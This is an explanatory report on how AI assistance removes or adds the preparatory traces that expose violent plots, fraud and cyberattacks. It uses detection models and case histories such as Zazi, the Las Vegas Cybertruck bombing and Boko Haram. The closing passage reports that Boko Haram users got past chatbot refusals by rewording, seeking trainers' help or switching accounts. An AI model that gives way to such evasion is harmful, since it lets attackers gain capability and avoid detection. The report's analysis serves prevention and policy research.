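# How AI affects the preparatory traces that expose attacks and fraud

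## What preparatory traces are and who used to see them

Police, banks, chemical sellers and network defenders often stop an attack or a fraud because somebody notices a step in its preparation. A preparatory trace is an observable sign of such a step, like a purchase, a message or an entry in a network log. Artificial intelligence affects these traces because it can now do part of the preparation itself, quickly and in private. This matters for violent plots, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and cyberattacks, where prevention depends on somebody being able to see the preparation.

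Two American cases, a little over fifteen years apart, illustrate the change. At the end of August 2008, Najibullah Zazi and others flew from Newark to Peshawar to fight for the Taliban. Al-Qaeda instead recruited and trained them, and asked them to go home and carry out suicide attacks. Zazi returned to the United States in January 2009. From June he reread his training notes and researched where to buy what he needed. He met others in New York, bought supplies in July and August, and on 8 September set off by car for New York, where the group intended to bomb the subway within days. The dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Najibullah Zazi Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Explosives*.

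Zazi exposed the plot when he emailed an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, urgently asking for technical advice. The National Security Agency was monitoring the courier's address and passed the messages to the FBI, which identified Zazi and followed him to New York. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US federal watchdog, judged that without this tip-off the plot "might have succeeded". British authorities had already come across the courier's address on a suspect's computer that spring, according to reporting by BuzzFeed's Ben Smith that Reason quoted.

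On 27 December 2024, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier planning an explosion, asked ChatGPT at least 17 questions within one hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies to users). Livelsberger rented a truck the next day, and on 1 January he shot himself as it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police: Cybertruck driver used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas explosion* (2025). Neither the FBI nor the local police had known of him, and the sheriff knew of no government system that would have flagged the questions.

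The comparison is rough. Livelsberger was a Special Forces master sergeant with years of training, he acted alone, and a federal official said the blast could have been far worse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters that the chatbot had given him information already public and had warned him against illegal acts, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. So AI may have given him little uplift, meaning extra ability beyond what other sources would give. He also still had to buy things and rent a vehicle. But Livelsberger asked a chatbot, while Zazi had sent his question to a man whose mail an intelligence agency was reading.

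Three more terms help describe such cases. Lead time is the time between the first observable trace and the harm. Zazi flew to Pakistan more than a year before the planned attack, but the emails that mattered came only days before it. If the questions to ChatGPT were Livelsberger's first trace, the lead time was five days. A detection point is a step where someone can notice a trace and act on it, such as the courier's mailbox. A chokepoint is a step that most routes to the harm must pass through and that is controlled by few enough parties that they can watch or block it. The mailbox was not a chokepoint, because a plotter who doesn't need the courier's advice doesn't write to it.

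### Dividing a harmful act into steps

People in several fields divide a harmful act into steps and ask who could interrupt each one. In criminology, the standard source is *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994), which borrows the idea of a script from cognitive science. People have a mental script for eating at a restaurant (enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave), and Cornish proposed that offenders have something similar for crimes. The steps of a crime script are preparation, entering the setting, waiting for the right conditions, the main act, its aftermath and the exit.

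Cornish wanted scripts because people who fight crime tend to see only part of it. For example, police investigating professional car theft focused on how thieves disguised the cars, which helps detection, and paid less attention to the other stages. A full script shows every point where someone could intervene. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's script for car theft lists a countermeasure beside each step: visible protection for tempting cars, alarms and immobilisers against theft, barriers at the car park exit, and surveillance of the places where thieves dump the vehicles.

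Computer security has the kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at the defence company Lockheed Martin from a US military targeting sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They were concerned with patient, well-resourced intruders who got past antivirus software, and they divided an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
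2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user has been fooled.
5. Installation: a backdoor gives the intruder lasting access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs.
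7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines.

The intruder has to get through all seven, so blocking any one defeats the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, while studying it, discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruders got past the earlier defences by changing their packaging and delivery, but they reused the exploit, which the defenders knew by then. The argument therefore depends on attackers reusing tools because new ones require money and effort, and it weakens if new tools come to require little of either.

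These fields had some contact with one another. Hutchins and colleagues cite earlier models of how bombers fund and deliver their devices, a seven-step US Army description of the terrorist planning cycle, and work that applied situational crime prevention, Cornish's school, to dishonest insiders. Banking and the control of dangerous materials came to the idea more through law. Compliance officers conventionally split money laundering into placing dirty money in the financial system, layering it through transfers and integrating it into ordinary wealth. A bank that sees conduct that looks criminal sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report. Governments also regulate precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into weapons, explosives or drugs, and they restrict who may hold or transfer dangerous pathogens. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman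 (1986) gave such third parties the lasting name "gatekeepers" and asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor profit from but could have prevented.

The table applies the method to five kinds of harm. Within each row, steps and traces run in the same order.

| Harm | Main steps | Trace each step leaves | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent plots | Forming the intention; seeking advice or helpers; getting weapons or materials; scouting the target | Remarks and posts; messages to others; sales records; repeated visits, camera footage | Family and friends; informants and intelligence agencies; sellers; guards and the public |
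| Chemicals | Learning a method; buying precursors and equipment; making and testing | Searches and questions; orders and deliveries; fumes, waste, injuries | Websites and forums; suppliers and carriers; neighbours, fire crews, hospitals |
| Biology | Learning laboratory technique; obtaining an organism or made-to-order DNA; growing and testing | Training and questions to specialists; orders and transfer records; use of equipment, accidental infections | Teachers and colleagues; culture collections and DNA suppliers; laboratory safety staff and doctors |
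| Fraud | Choosing victims; making contact; winning trust; taking payment; moving the money | Purchases of personal data; clumsy or mass-sent messages; odd requests; unusual payments; rapid transfers | Investigators watching criminal markets; email, telephone and social media firms; victims and relatives; banks |
| Cyberattacks | Reconnaissance; delivery; exploitation and installation; command and control; taking data | Unusual web traffic; suspicious emails; alerts on the machine; outgoing connections; log entries | Site operators; the employees who receive the emails; network defenders; internet and hosting providers |

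Many of the people in the last column have no security training. They are relatives, shop assistants or office workers who open an email and find it strange.

### How AI removes traces, and the one it adds

Klempner (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists' lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. People who lack a capability have to acquire it, and much of what others see is the steps they take to do so. AI can replace some of these steps and shorten others, which this report calls compression. Compression removes traces in four ways.

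AI takes the place of people the plotter would otherwise have asked. A human mentor can answer follow-up questions, which a manual cannot, but every conversation with one risks reaching an informant or a wiretap. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that AI combines a mentor's adaptability with the secrecy of working alone. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, treats this secrecy as a danger separate from better technical advice. Law enforcement foils a large share of bomb plots, so more could succeed if plotters had less need to contact others, even if their skill stayed the same. The report adds that AI safety tests may be neglecting this effect. Zazi is close to a pure example, because he already had training, notes and materials and was exposed by a question he still needed to ask.

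Searching and practice also leave traces, and AI replaces some of both. One exchange with a chatbot can replace weeks of forum posts, library loans and trips to shops. Practice is harder to replace. Cornish, drawing on psychology, distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing how to do it, and repetition turns the first into the second. Troubleshooting advice can reduce the number of failed attempts. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model long since surpassed by newer ones, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's digest of an international scientific review. But carrying out a protocol takes more than answering questions about it. Kempkey and colleagues note that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because getting materials,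 building devices and deploying them unnoticed remained hard.

Mistakes have also protected potential victims. Bad grammar gives away a fraudulent email, and a failed test or a burned hand can bring an attacker to the attention of the fire brigade or a doctor. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and argues that easier access to information can overcome both. The case is stronger for persuasion, since language models produce fluent text. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, expects them to quickly tailor fundraising appeals to individuals and cultures, and to help with fraud and hiding the proceeds. In physical work, AI may introduce new errors. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (*CTC Sentinel*, May 2026) notes that chatbots' tendency to invent facts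 is a problem for terrorists too.

Finally, AI shortens the time needed to prepare an attack. The larger change may come from AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out a chain of actions with little supervision. Kempkey and colleagues think agents could cut some timelines from weeks to hours and eliminate handovers between specialists, each of which gives someone a chance to notice the plot. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that AI has made attacks more successful. Travel, delivery and construction still take about as long as before, so AI may remove most of a plot's planning time but very few of its physical steps.

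Some attacks take little preparation, so AI has little to shorten. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* observes that vehicles, guns and simple bombs work well enough for most terrorist groups and demand little technical sophistication. Someone planning to drive into a crowd never much needed a mentor. The *CTC Sentinel* article finds that current cases show gains in efficiency but no new capabilities. Greater efficiency is enough to reduce traces, though, because a plotter who does the same things faster and without help reveals less to other people.

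AI also creates a trace, because a chatbot that runs on a company's servers can leave a record there of what the user asked. The same article lists this among the risks that terrorists take in using one. In Las Vegas, the police could read out Livelsberger's questions within a week, but only after the explosion. In a July 2026 article, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argued that the authorities still lacked a well-developed legal way to get such data, although companies sometimes refer users to the police themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, may leave no such record. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports from the same international review that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace.

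### Five tests of a good chokepoint

If AI reduces the traces left at some steps, detection has to rely more on the remaining steps, which differ a good deal in how well they can expose attacks and fraud. A step is a good chokepoint if nobody can skip it, few parties control it, someone there has a duty to act, there is time to act, and the false alarms are bearable.

Whether a plotter can skip a step depends on the tools available at the time. In 2009, someone stuck on a technical problem almost always had to ask another person. Controls on buying materials are more durable, because advice can't produce a physical object. But offenders may switch to another route, supplier or target when the usual one is controlled, which criminologists call displacement. Cornish expected this, since he saw offenders as working in a hostile environment and developing their scripts by finding ways past obstacles.

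The number of parties matters because each of them has to be competent and alert. When a product is sold in thousands of shops, spotting a suspicious purchase depends on thousands of shop assistants, whereas a handful of specialist suppliers can train their staff and share information. Each party also needs a reason to act. Kraakman's gatekeepers could prevent misconduct but lose little by ignoring it, which is why the law sometimes makes them liable. A firm with no duty to report may notice a trace and do nothing about it.

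Time to act must cover noticing the trace, identifying the person and reaching them. The FBI did all of this with Zazi within days, and it helped that he still had to cross half the country. If an alert sits in a queue until after the attack, it can serve only as evidence for the investigation.

False alarms depend heavily on the base rate, meaning how common real plots are among the cases examined. Anyone in Colorado who writes to an al-Qaeda courier about explosives warrants investigation, but almost nobody who buys a cleaning product does. PCLOB found about thirty cases in which surveillance under Section 702, the law used to catch Zazi, had given the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and most of these began with narrow monitoring of one specific person. Even so, the programme had 89,138 targets in 2013 alone. Controls on ordinary goods and services affect even more people. Cornish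 saw it as a strength of situational prevention that it can "constrain the criminal actions of us all" without anyone having to identify the offender first, but most of the people who are then delayed, questioned or refused have done nothing wrong.

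## How lost steps and lost time change the chance of detection

A plot ends when someone finds it, when the plotters carry it out, or when they give up. In *Terror Queues*, Edward Kaplan (2010) modelled the race between detection and attack using queueing theory, which call centres use to decide how many staff they need. New plots are the customers, and undercover agents or informants are the staff. An agent serves a plot by finding it, infiltrating it and staying with it until the arrests. Plotters who attack first are like callers who hang up before anyone answers. Unlike call-centre staff, agents have to look for their customers, so some agents can be idle while plots remain undetected.

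Kaplan, who teaches at Yale, illustrates the model with invented numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | New plots per year | 100 |
| μ | Rate at which an undetected plot reaches its attack (1/μ is the average time it needs) | 1 per year |
| f | Number of agents | 30 |
| δ | Rate at which one free agent finds any one plot | 0.1 per year |
| ρ | Rate at which an agent who has found a plot brings it to an end | 4 per year, or three months per plot |
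| X | Undetected plots in progress | 40 on average |
| Y | Detected plots, each occupying one agent | 15 on average |

At any moment f − Y agents are free to search. Each undetected plot therefore faces a detection rate d = δ(f − Y), and it reaches completion at a rate m = μ. The chance that detection comes first is

d / (d + m).

In the example, 15 free agents give d = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 per year, and m is 1 per year. Agents therefore find 1.5 of every 2.5 plots, or 60%. Kaplan gets the same figure from the full model.

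When hardly any agents are busy, d is δf. Kaplan gives the average number of undetected plots in that case as α/(μ + δf), and the simple formula follows from it. But the chance of detection would be 75% if all 30 agents were free, so an estimate that ignores the time agents spend on plots they have already found will be too high.

False leads take up even more of that time. Kaplan extends the model to include them and illustrates it with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007. On average, 19 bombings a year succeeded and the security services stopped 66, or 78%. The number of Israeli undercover teams is secret, so Kaplan assumes 50, and also assumes that only a tenth of the cases they close are real. On those assumptions, about 37 teams are chasing false leads at any time, four are following real plots and fewer than nine are searching. Without false leads, the same equations give a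 detection rate of about 95%. The assumed share of false leads may be plausible. In slides also titled *Terror Queues*, Kaplan quotes a US Justice Department audit which found that the FBI documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007. The FBI concluded that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism.

### How long plots last

The model requires an estimate of how long plots take. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, found no such estimate in the open literature and made one from court records. He started with a New York University database of 1,054 terrorism-related prosecutions between September 2001 and June 2011. Most defendants had no link to a specific plot against the United States, and many were accused only of giving terrorists material support. Kaplan found 26 jihadi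 cases with specific plans to attack Americans and added nine from other sources. Of these 35 plots, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempt.

Nobody can say exactly when a plot begins, perhaps not even the plotters. Kaplan therefore looked for the earliest and latest dates on which each plot could have begun. For Zazi's plot against the New York subway, he chose 28 August 2008, when Zazi left for Pakistan, and 1 December 2008. The plot ended on 19 September 2009, so it lasted between 292 and 387 days. Kaplan could find both dates for 30 of the 35 plots. He then fitted a distribution of durations, treating every start date between the two limits as equally likely and correcting for plots that the study period cut off.

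The average plot duration was 270 days, with a standard error of about 40. Kaplan estimated that 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days. Multiplying the average duration by the rate of new plots gives about three plots in progress at any time.

These durations cover only plots that reached an arrest or an attack. If plots that fizzled out tended to be longer or shorter, the average for all plots would be different. Kaplan also measures up to the arrest, which may come long after detection because the FBI often lets a plot run while it collects evidence. An article on Kaplan's work by IIASA, an Austrian research institute, describes a 2012 case in which undercover agents spent months with a man who wanted to bomb the New York Federal Reserve, supplied a fake bomb and arrested him after he tried to set it off. A court record of such a case gives the combined length of the plot and the investigation.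 Thirty jihadi plots in one country, from before chatbots, are also a small basis for estimating how long a fraud or a chemical plot takes.

### What happens when plots become shorter

The IIASA article reports a calculation by Kaplan that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise detection from 80% to 89%. The simple formula gives the same result. Of the 35 plots, 80% ended in arrests, so d is four times m. Doubling the number of agents makes d eight times m, which raises detection to 8/9, or 89%. Each further increase in agents would add less, and detection would never reach 100%.

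Compression raises m instead. If plotters need half the time, m doubles, d/m falls from 4 to 2, and the chance of detection falls to 67%. The last three rows of this table illustrate the arithmetic and are not Kaplan's findings. The right-hand column uses a different assumption, that every plot takes exactly the same time.

| Change | d/m | Detection by the simple formula | Detection if all plots take equally long |
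|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Twice as many agents | 8 | 89% | 96% |
| AI removes a planning phase that fills a third of the time | 2.7 | 73% | 66% |
| Plots take half as long | 2 | 67% | 55% |
| Plots take a tenth as long | 0.4 | 29% | 15% |

The columns differ because the simple formula assumes that plots finish at a constant rate, however long they have been going, so some finish within days and others take years. Kaplan tested that pattern on the 30 durations and rejected it in favour of a two-phase model, in which plotters first choose a target and method, then arrange the logistics and carry out the plan. If an attack has two equal phases, halving the time it needs lowers detection to 62%, which is between the two columns. The constant rates are also doubtful because, if 80% of plots end by detection after 270 days on average, they imply that an undisturbed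 plot would take nearly four years, which seems much too long.

The two-phase fit gives some support to the row about planning. When Kaplan let the phases differ in length, they averaged about 97 and 174 days, so the shorter one took up roughly a third of the total time. However, the calculation can't show which phase comes first, and two equal phases fit the data about as well.

*The economics behind detecting terror plots*, a later paper by Kaplan, raises a more serious objection to the lower rows. Kaplan observes that plotters do more as the attack approaches, which gives agents more chances to notice them. He proposes that the chance of detection at any moment is proportional to the chance of attack, and finds the US data consistent with this. If the detection rate is always k times the attack rate, the share of plots detected is k/(k + 1), however long they last. With k = 4, this is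 80%, and doubling k raises it to the same 89%. So the published figure still holds without constant rates, but shorter plots may not have the effect shown in the lower rows.

If plotters perform the same visible acts in half the time, and each act, such as an odd purchase, is as likely to be noticed as before, their overall chance of being noticed stays the same. Working faster lowers that chance when noticing takes time, for example when an informant has to win the plotters' trust or an analyst goes through records once a month. Otherwise, the chance falls only if AI removes some of the acts or makes them less conspicuous. The 67% and 29% are best read as the outcome when detection depends entirely on elapsed time.

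### The share of past detection

A better calculation treats each phase of a plot separately. Let tᵢ be the length of phase i in days, and hᵢ the rate at which somebody detects the plot during that phase. A rate of 0.03 means roughly a 3% chance each day. The chance of getting through phase i undetected is exp(−hᵢtᵢ), because the small daily chances of survival multiply. Multiplying across all the phases gives the chance of staying undetected throughout:

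exp(−Σ hᵢtᵢ).

Each phase thus contributes hᵢtᵢ to the total, and a long phase contributes little if nobody is watching. Take an invented plot of 215 days:

| Phase | Days (tᵢ) | Detection rate per day (hᵢ) | Contribution (hᵢtᵢ) | Plots first detected here, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and choosing a target | 120 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Asking other people for advice and help | 30 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 56 |
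| Buying, building and scouting | 65 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 18 |
| Total | 215 | | 1.61 | 80 |

If AI removes all the reading, the plot becomes 56% shorter, but the chance of detection falls only from 80% to 79%. If AI replaces the people the plotters would have asked, the plot becomes 14% shorter and the chance of detection falls to 51%. The fall depends on the share of past detection that came from the steps AI removes, so the time saved is a poor guide to it.

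Anyone with records of foiled plots, blocked frauds or intercepted intrusions can find the step that first exposed each one and check whether AI now makes that step unnecessary. The share of cases where it does is an upper limit on the loss of detection, provided that people watch the remaining steps as well as before. In the example, 56 of every 100 plots came to light when the plotters asked for help, but detection falls by only 29 percentage points because later purchases and scouting expose about half of those 56. If the removed step was the last one that anybody watched, the whole share is lost.

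*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) similarly represents an intrusion as a countdown that the intruder has to wait out while the program repeatedly tests whether the defender has noticed. In this model, intruders get thrown out very quickly unless they are several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at detecting, because small chances of detection add up. With a 1% chance of detection at each test, an intruder survives 100 tests 37% of the time and 50 tests 61% of the time. Being faster therefore helps an intruder a lot if the tests happen on a schedule, but not if each test follows from an action the intruder still has to take.

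In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021) give every step of an attack its own duration and chance of detection. Their example attack begins in an office network and moves into the controls of a power grid. They calculate at which step better detection would most reduce the time the attacker spends inside and ready to strike. This approaches the question of how steps and time affect detection from the defender's side. Some of the probabilities are expert judgements. Violent plots have no comparable tests of each step, so the evidence is limited to the histories of cases that came to light.

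### Whether there is time to react

Kaplan assumes that once agents have found a plot, they always stop it in time. Computer security has a rule for when this holds. The security consultant Winn Schwartau calls it time-based security and writes it as

P > D + R,

where P is the time that the protection holds out against an attacker, D the time needed to detect the attack and R the time needed to react. A defence works if breaking through takes longer than detection and reaction together.

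Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. An alarm goes off within a second, and the police need at least two minutes to take the call and arrive. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a thief can carry off in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau supposes that software detects an intruder in ten seconds, but that alerting somebody, getting them to a keyboard and fixing the problem takes another nine minutes. Faster detection would hardly shorten the exposure. Schwartau considers reaction the most neglected part of security.

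Engineers who protect buildings do a similar calculation. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* is a program that estimates the probability that guards arrive before intruders finish. Delaying the intruders with a fence or a vault door helps only after someone detects them, because the guards don't set out until then. For a plot, P is the lead time, so the months a plotter spends reading give investigators no time if the first trace comes afterwards.

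Shorter preparation can therefore let an attack succeed even when people notice just as much as before. Suppose that a plotter's purchase is the first trace and the attack follows 30 days later. The seller's report takes 10 days to reach an investigator, who needs 12 more to identify and find the buyer, which leaves eight days before the attack. If AI troubleshooting lets the plotter finish building and attack after 20 days, the investigator arrives two days late.

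The rule is hard to apply because few organisations record the times. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, searched a public database and found an exact discovery time for only 150 of 1,795 hacking and malware incidents. They found five exact values for the time intruders took to remove data.

### What the models leave out

Multiplying the phases together assumes they are independent, but a careless plotter is likely to be careless throughout. Suppose that two steps would each expose half of all plots. If the steps are independent, together they expose 75% of plots, and losing one lowers detection by 25 percentage points. If both expose the same careless half, together they expose only 50%, and losing one makes no difference. The formula therefore exaggerates the harm from losing a single step. But a chatbot that helps with several steps could make the same plotter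 less conspicuous at all of them. Halving every detection rate in the invented plot above would lower the overall chance of detection from 80% to 55% without removing any step.

Missing cases also distort the starting detection rate. Kaplan could work out that 80% of plots ended in arrest because bombings and shootings are hard to overlook, so the successful attacks are in the data. Victims of fraud or data theft may never find out. When they don't, a detection rate based on known cases is too high, and the steps that exposed the known offenders may be a poor guide to those nobody caught. Sting operations also inflate the terrorism figure, since some of the people arrested might never have managed an attack without the agents' help.

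AI could also lead more people to plot attacks. In Kaplan's example, 100 plots a year produce 40 attacks. If the number of plots doubles and nothing else changes, his equations give about 112 attacks, because more of the agents are busy and detection falls from 60% to 44%. This would happen even if AI removed no traces. More reports can cause a similar problem for the people who read them. Feinstein and Kaplan model an intelligence agency that divides its resources between collecting information and analysing it, and show the harm from the queues that form when it collects more than it can analyse.

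*Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) models how terrorists and the government respond to each other, with terrorists choosing how often to attack and the government adjusting the number of agents. Offsetting shorter plots by hiring alone would be expensive. By the simple formula, restoring 80% detection takes twice as many agents if plots take half as long, and ten times as many if they take a tenth as long. Kaplan notes that in 2004 the FBI had 2,398 of its 11,881 special agents on counterterrorism, so a tenfold increase would need about twice the entire force.

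Investigators can also watch the remaining steps more closely. In the invented plot, losing the conversations lowered detection to 51%. Doubling the detection rate during buying, building and scouting would bring it back to 74%, although nobody would see the plotter's questions. Watching more closely would probably also produce many more false alarms.

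## Violent plots and the people who exposed them

Researchers have learned how violent plots come to light mainly by collecting case histories. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) used public information on 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 to establish what had exposed each one, or could have. Some of the 86 ended in attacks, so the sample includes missed clues as well as useful ones. *Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016) covered 150 plots from 1995 to 2012. Al-Qaeda and its allies accounted for almost 40% of these, and white supremacists, militias and other anti-government extremists for about another 40%. Kaplan's figures for how long plots last come only from jihadi cases, so they may not hold for most plots in a sample like this.

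The 2010 study's recommendations indicate where its researchers thought the useful clues were. Strom and colleagues put the vigilance of the police and the public first, and stressed the role of the more than 17,000 state and local law enforcement agencies in the United States. They wanted officers to learn to recognise terrorism during routine criminal investigations, and warned against tactics that alienate local communities. They also asked for checks that initial clues are followed up properly and the findings shared. Most of this is ordinary police work, unlike the interception of emails that exposed Zazi.

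Plots come to light in at least six ways, each of which depends on a different action by the plotter. A tip comes from someone who has no arrangement with the police, such as a parent or a neighbour. An informant already reports to the police, and an undercover agent is an officer posing as a sympathiser or supplier. The last column of the table is an inference from how each way works.

| Route | What the plotter does | What AI could change |
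|---|---|---|
| Tip | Tells someone, or behaves oddly in front of them | A chatbot can replace people the plotter would have asked for advice, but not family or neighbours |
| Informant | Confides in or recruits someone who reports to the authorities | The plotter needs fewer advisers |
| Undercover agent | Accepts help or weapons from an officer | The plotter needs less advice but still needs weapons |
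| Interception | Writes to someone whose messages an agency reads | The question goes to an AI company instead |
| Purchase | Buys something that makes a seller suspicious | Very little |
| Chance | Commits another offence, or leaves evidence that police find while looking for something else | Shorter preparation leaves less time for this |

Plots are often exposed through several routes. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a serviceman money for rifles and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016. A Ukrainian court convicted him two years later (Kempkey et al.). A researcher could count this case as a purchase, a tip or an undercover operation, so the share of plots attributed to each route depends partly on whether one counts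 the first clue or the decisive one. A chatbot could have answered any technical questions Moutaux had, but he would still have needed someone to sell him the rifles.

Lone plotters have no accomplices who could inform on them, and Strom and colleagues recommended paying particular attention to them. But lone plotters don't always keep quiet. In Finland in 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three fellow students. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that he allegedly shared a manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack and asked on social media for someone to save the video. The manifesto gave no political motive. The European Union's counter-terrorism coordinator told Cook that such attackers use violence to gain status in online communities. They have to tell somebody to gain that status, so some of them will leave traces that using AI wouldn't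 remove.

But plotters may confide in a chatbot instead of a person. Before police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, he had talked to an AI "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. A person might have reported him to the police. CSIS expects chatbots to become companions and confidants for some isolated people, and warns that extremist versions could encourage their commitment to violence. If so, AI may affect tips from friends and relatives as well as contact with technical advisers, even when the plotter only wants company.

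### Greater skill and lower visibility

GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes two channels through which AI could make bomb plots more dangerous, greater technical skill and lower visibility. Plots could become less visible because plotters need less contact with others, or because AI advises them on how to avoid getting caught. GovAI's preliminary review of historical cases found precedents for both channels.

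The two channels multiply. Suppose that the authorities discover 80 of every 100 plots, and that half of the remaining 20 attacks fail because of technical mistakes. These are invented numbers, but they show how much each channel contributes:

| Change | Plots that escape detection | Attacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 |
| Better skill: 75% of undetected attacks work | 20 | 15 |
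| Lower visibility: detection falls from 80% to 70% | 30 | 15 |
| Both | 30 | 22.5 |

In this example, a fall of ten percentage points in the detection rate adds as many successful attacks as a rise of 25 points in the technical success rate. When the authorities stop most plots, few escape, so a slight drop in detection greatly increases the number that do. Even perfect technical skill could only double the number of successful attacks.

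The second channel works mainly by sparing plotters the risk of consulting a human mentor. According to *AI and Bomb Plots*, AI increasingly offers some of the same help as terrorists who mentor others online, including tailored guidance, troubleshooting and the ability to work from pictures as well as text. As AI comes closer to matching a mentor, plotters have less reason to look for one. This also weakens undercover work, because an officer posing as an experienced bomber is useful only if plotters seek one out.

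An accomplice is harder for AI to replace, because accomplices can drive, keep watch, lend money or collect a delivery, and a chatbot can do little of this. CSIS observes that advanced operations usually require trust, coordination, financing and experience, that AI does not replace an organisation, and that extensive experimentation exposes a group to intelligence agencies. But if a plot needs a second person only for their technical knowledge, AI could allow one person to carry it out alone. There would then be no recruitment, no messages between plotters and no accomplice who might have second thoughts and call the police.

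With AI, some people may also carry on with plots they would once have abandoned for lack of help. Because they never approach anyone, they are harder to find than the average plotter of the past.

Kempkey and colleagues use a broader model, in which expected harm is the rate of attempted attacks multiplied by their success rate and their severity. They judge it "a realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will raise the attempt and success rates in the near term, and likely or probable once AI agents become more capable. These judgements concern catastrophic terrorism and don't estimate the size of the increases. The model has no separate term for detection. A plot that police foil and a bomb that fails to explode both lower the success rate, so readers can't tell from the model which of GovAI's channels caused a change.

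### What plotters have used AI for

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* by its researchers Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova on 28 October 2026. They identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave support. They left out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda, because they wanted to know whether it plays a part in preparing attacks. They open with a recent arrest in Montreal, where police suspect a teenager of planning a school attack and allege that he used AI in the potential planning.

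This collection of plots is much better evidence of chatbot use than an experiment in which researchers pretend to be terrorists, but it is weaker evidence about detection. It includes a plot only if police discover it or the plotter attacks, and investigators then find out about the chatbot. It therefore omits plotters whom AI helped to stay hidden until they gave up, and those who used a model that left no record. Chatbots are also now an everyday tool, so more plotters will have used one whether or not it helped them.

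To test GovAI's second channel, researchers would have to compare the first clues in AI-assisted plots with those in similar earlier plots. Twelve cases are too few for this. If contact with other people used to expose half of all plots, one would expect six such cases in a sample of twelve, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in five, so a real decline of a third could easily go unnoticed.

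A plotter may also use AI alongside other sources. CSIS cites Indian investigators who reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, a man with links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT. It is hard to know what the chatbot added in such cases.

#### The interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed account of AI use inside a terrorist organisation comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group with two rival factions, one aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions used commercial chatbots before, during and after operations, for example to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, adjust tactics and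 review what had gone wrong. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks with smaller units.

They also described how the factions organised their use of chatbots. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders in the Islamic State faction, and around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions created specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they gave their questions to a commander or a specialist, who passed back the answers. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users found ways round the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help or changed accounts.

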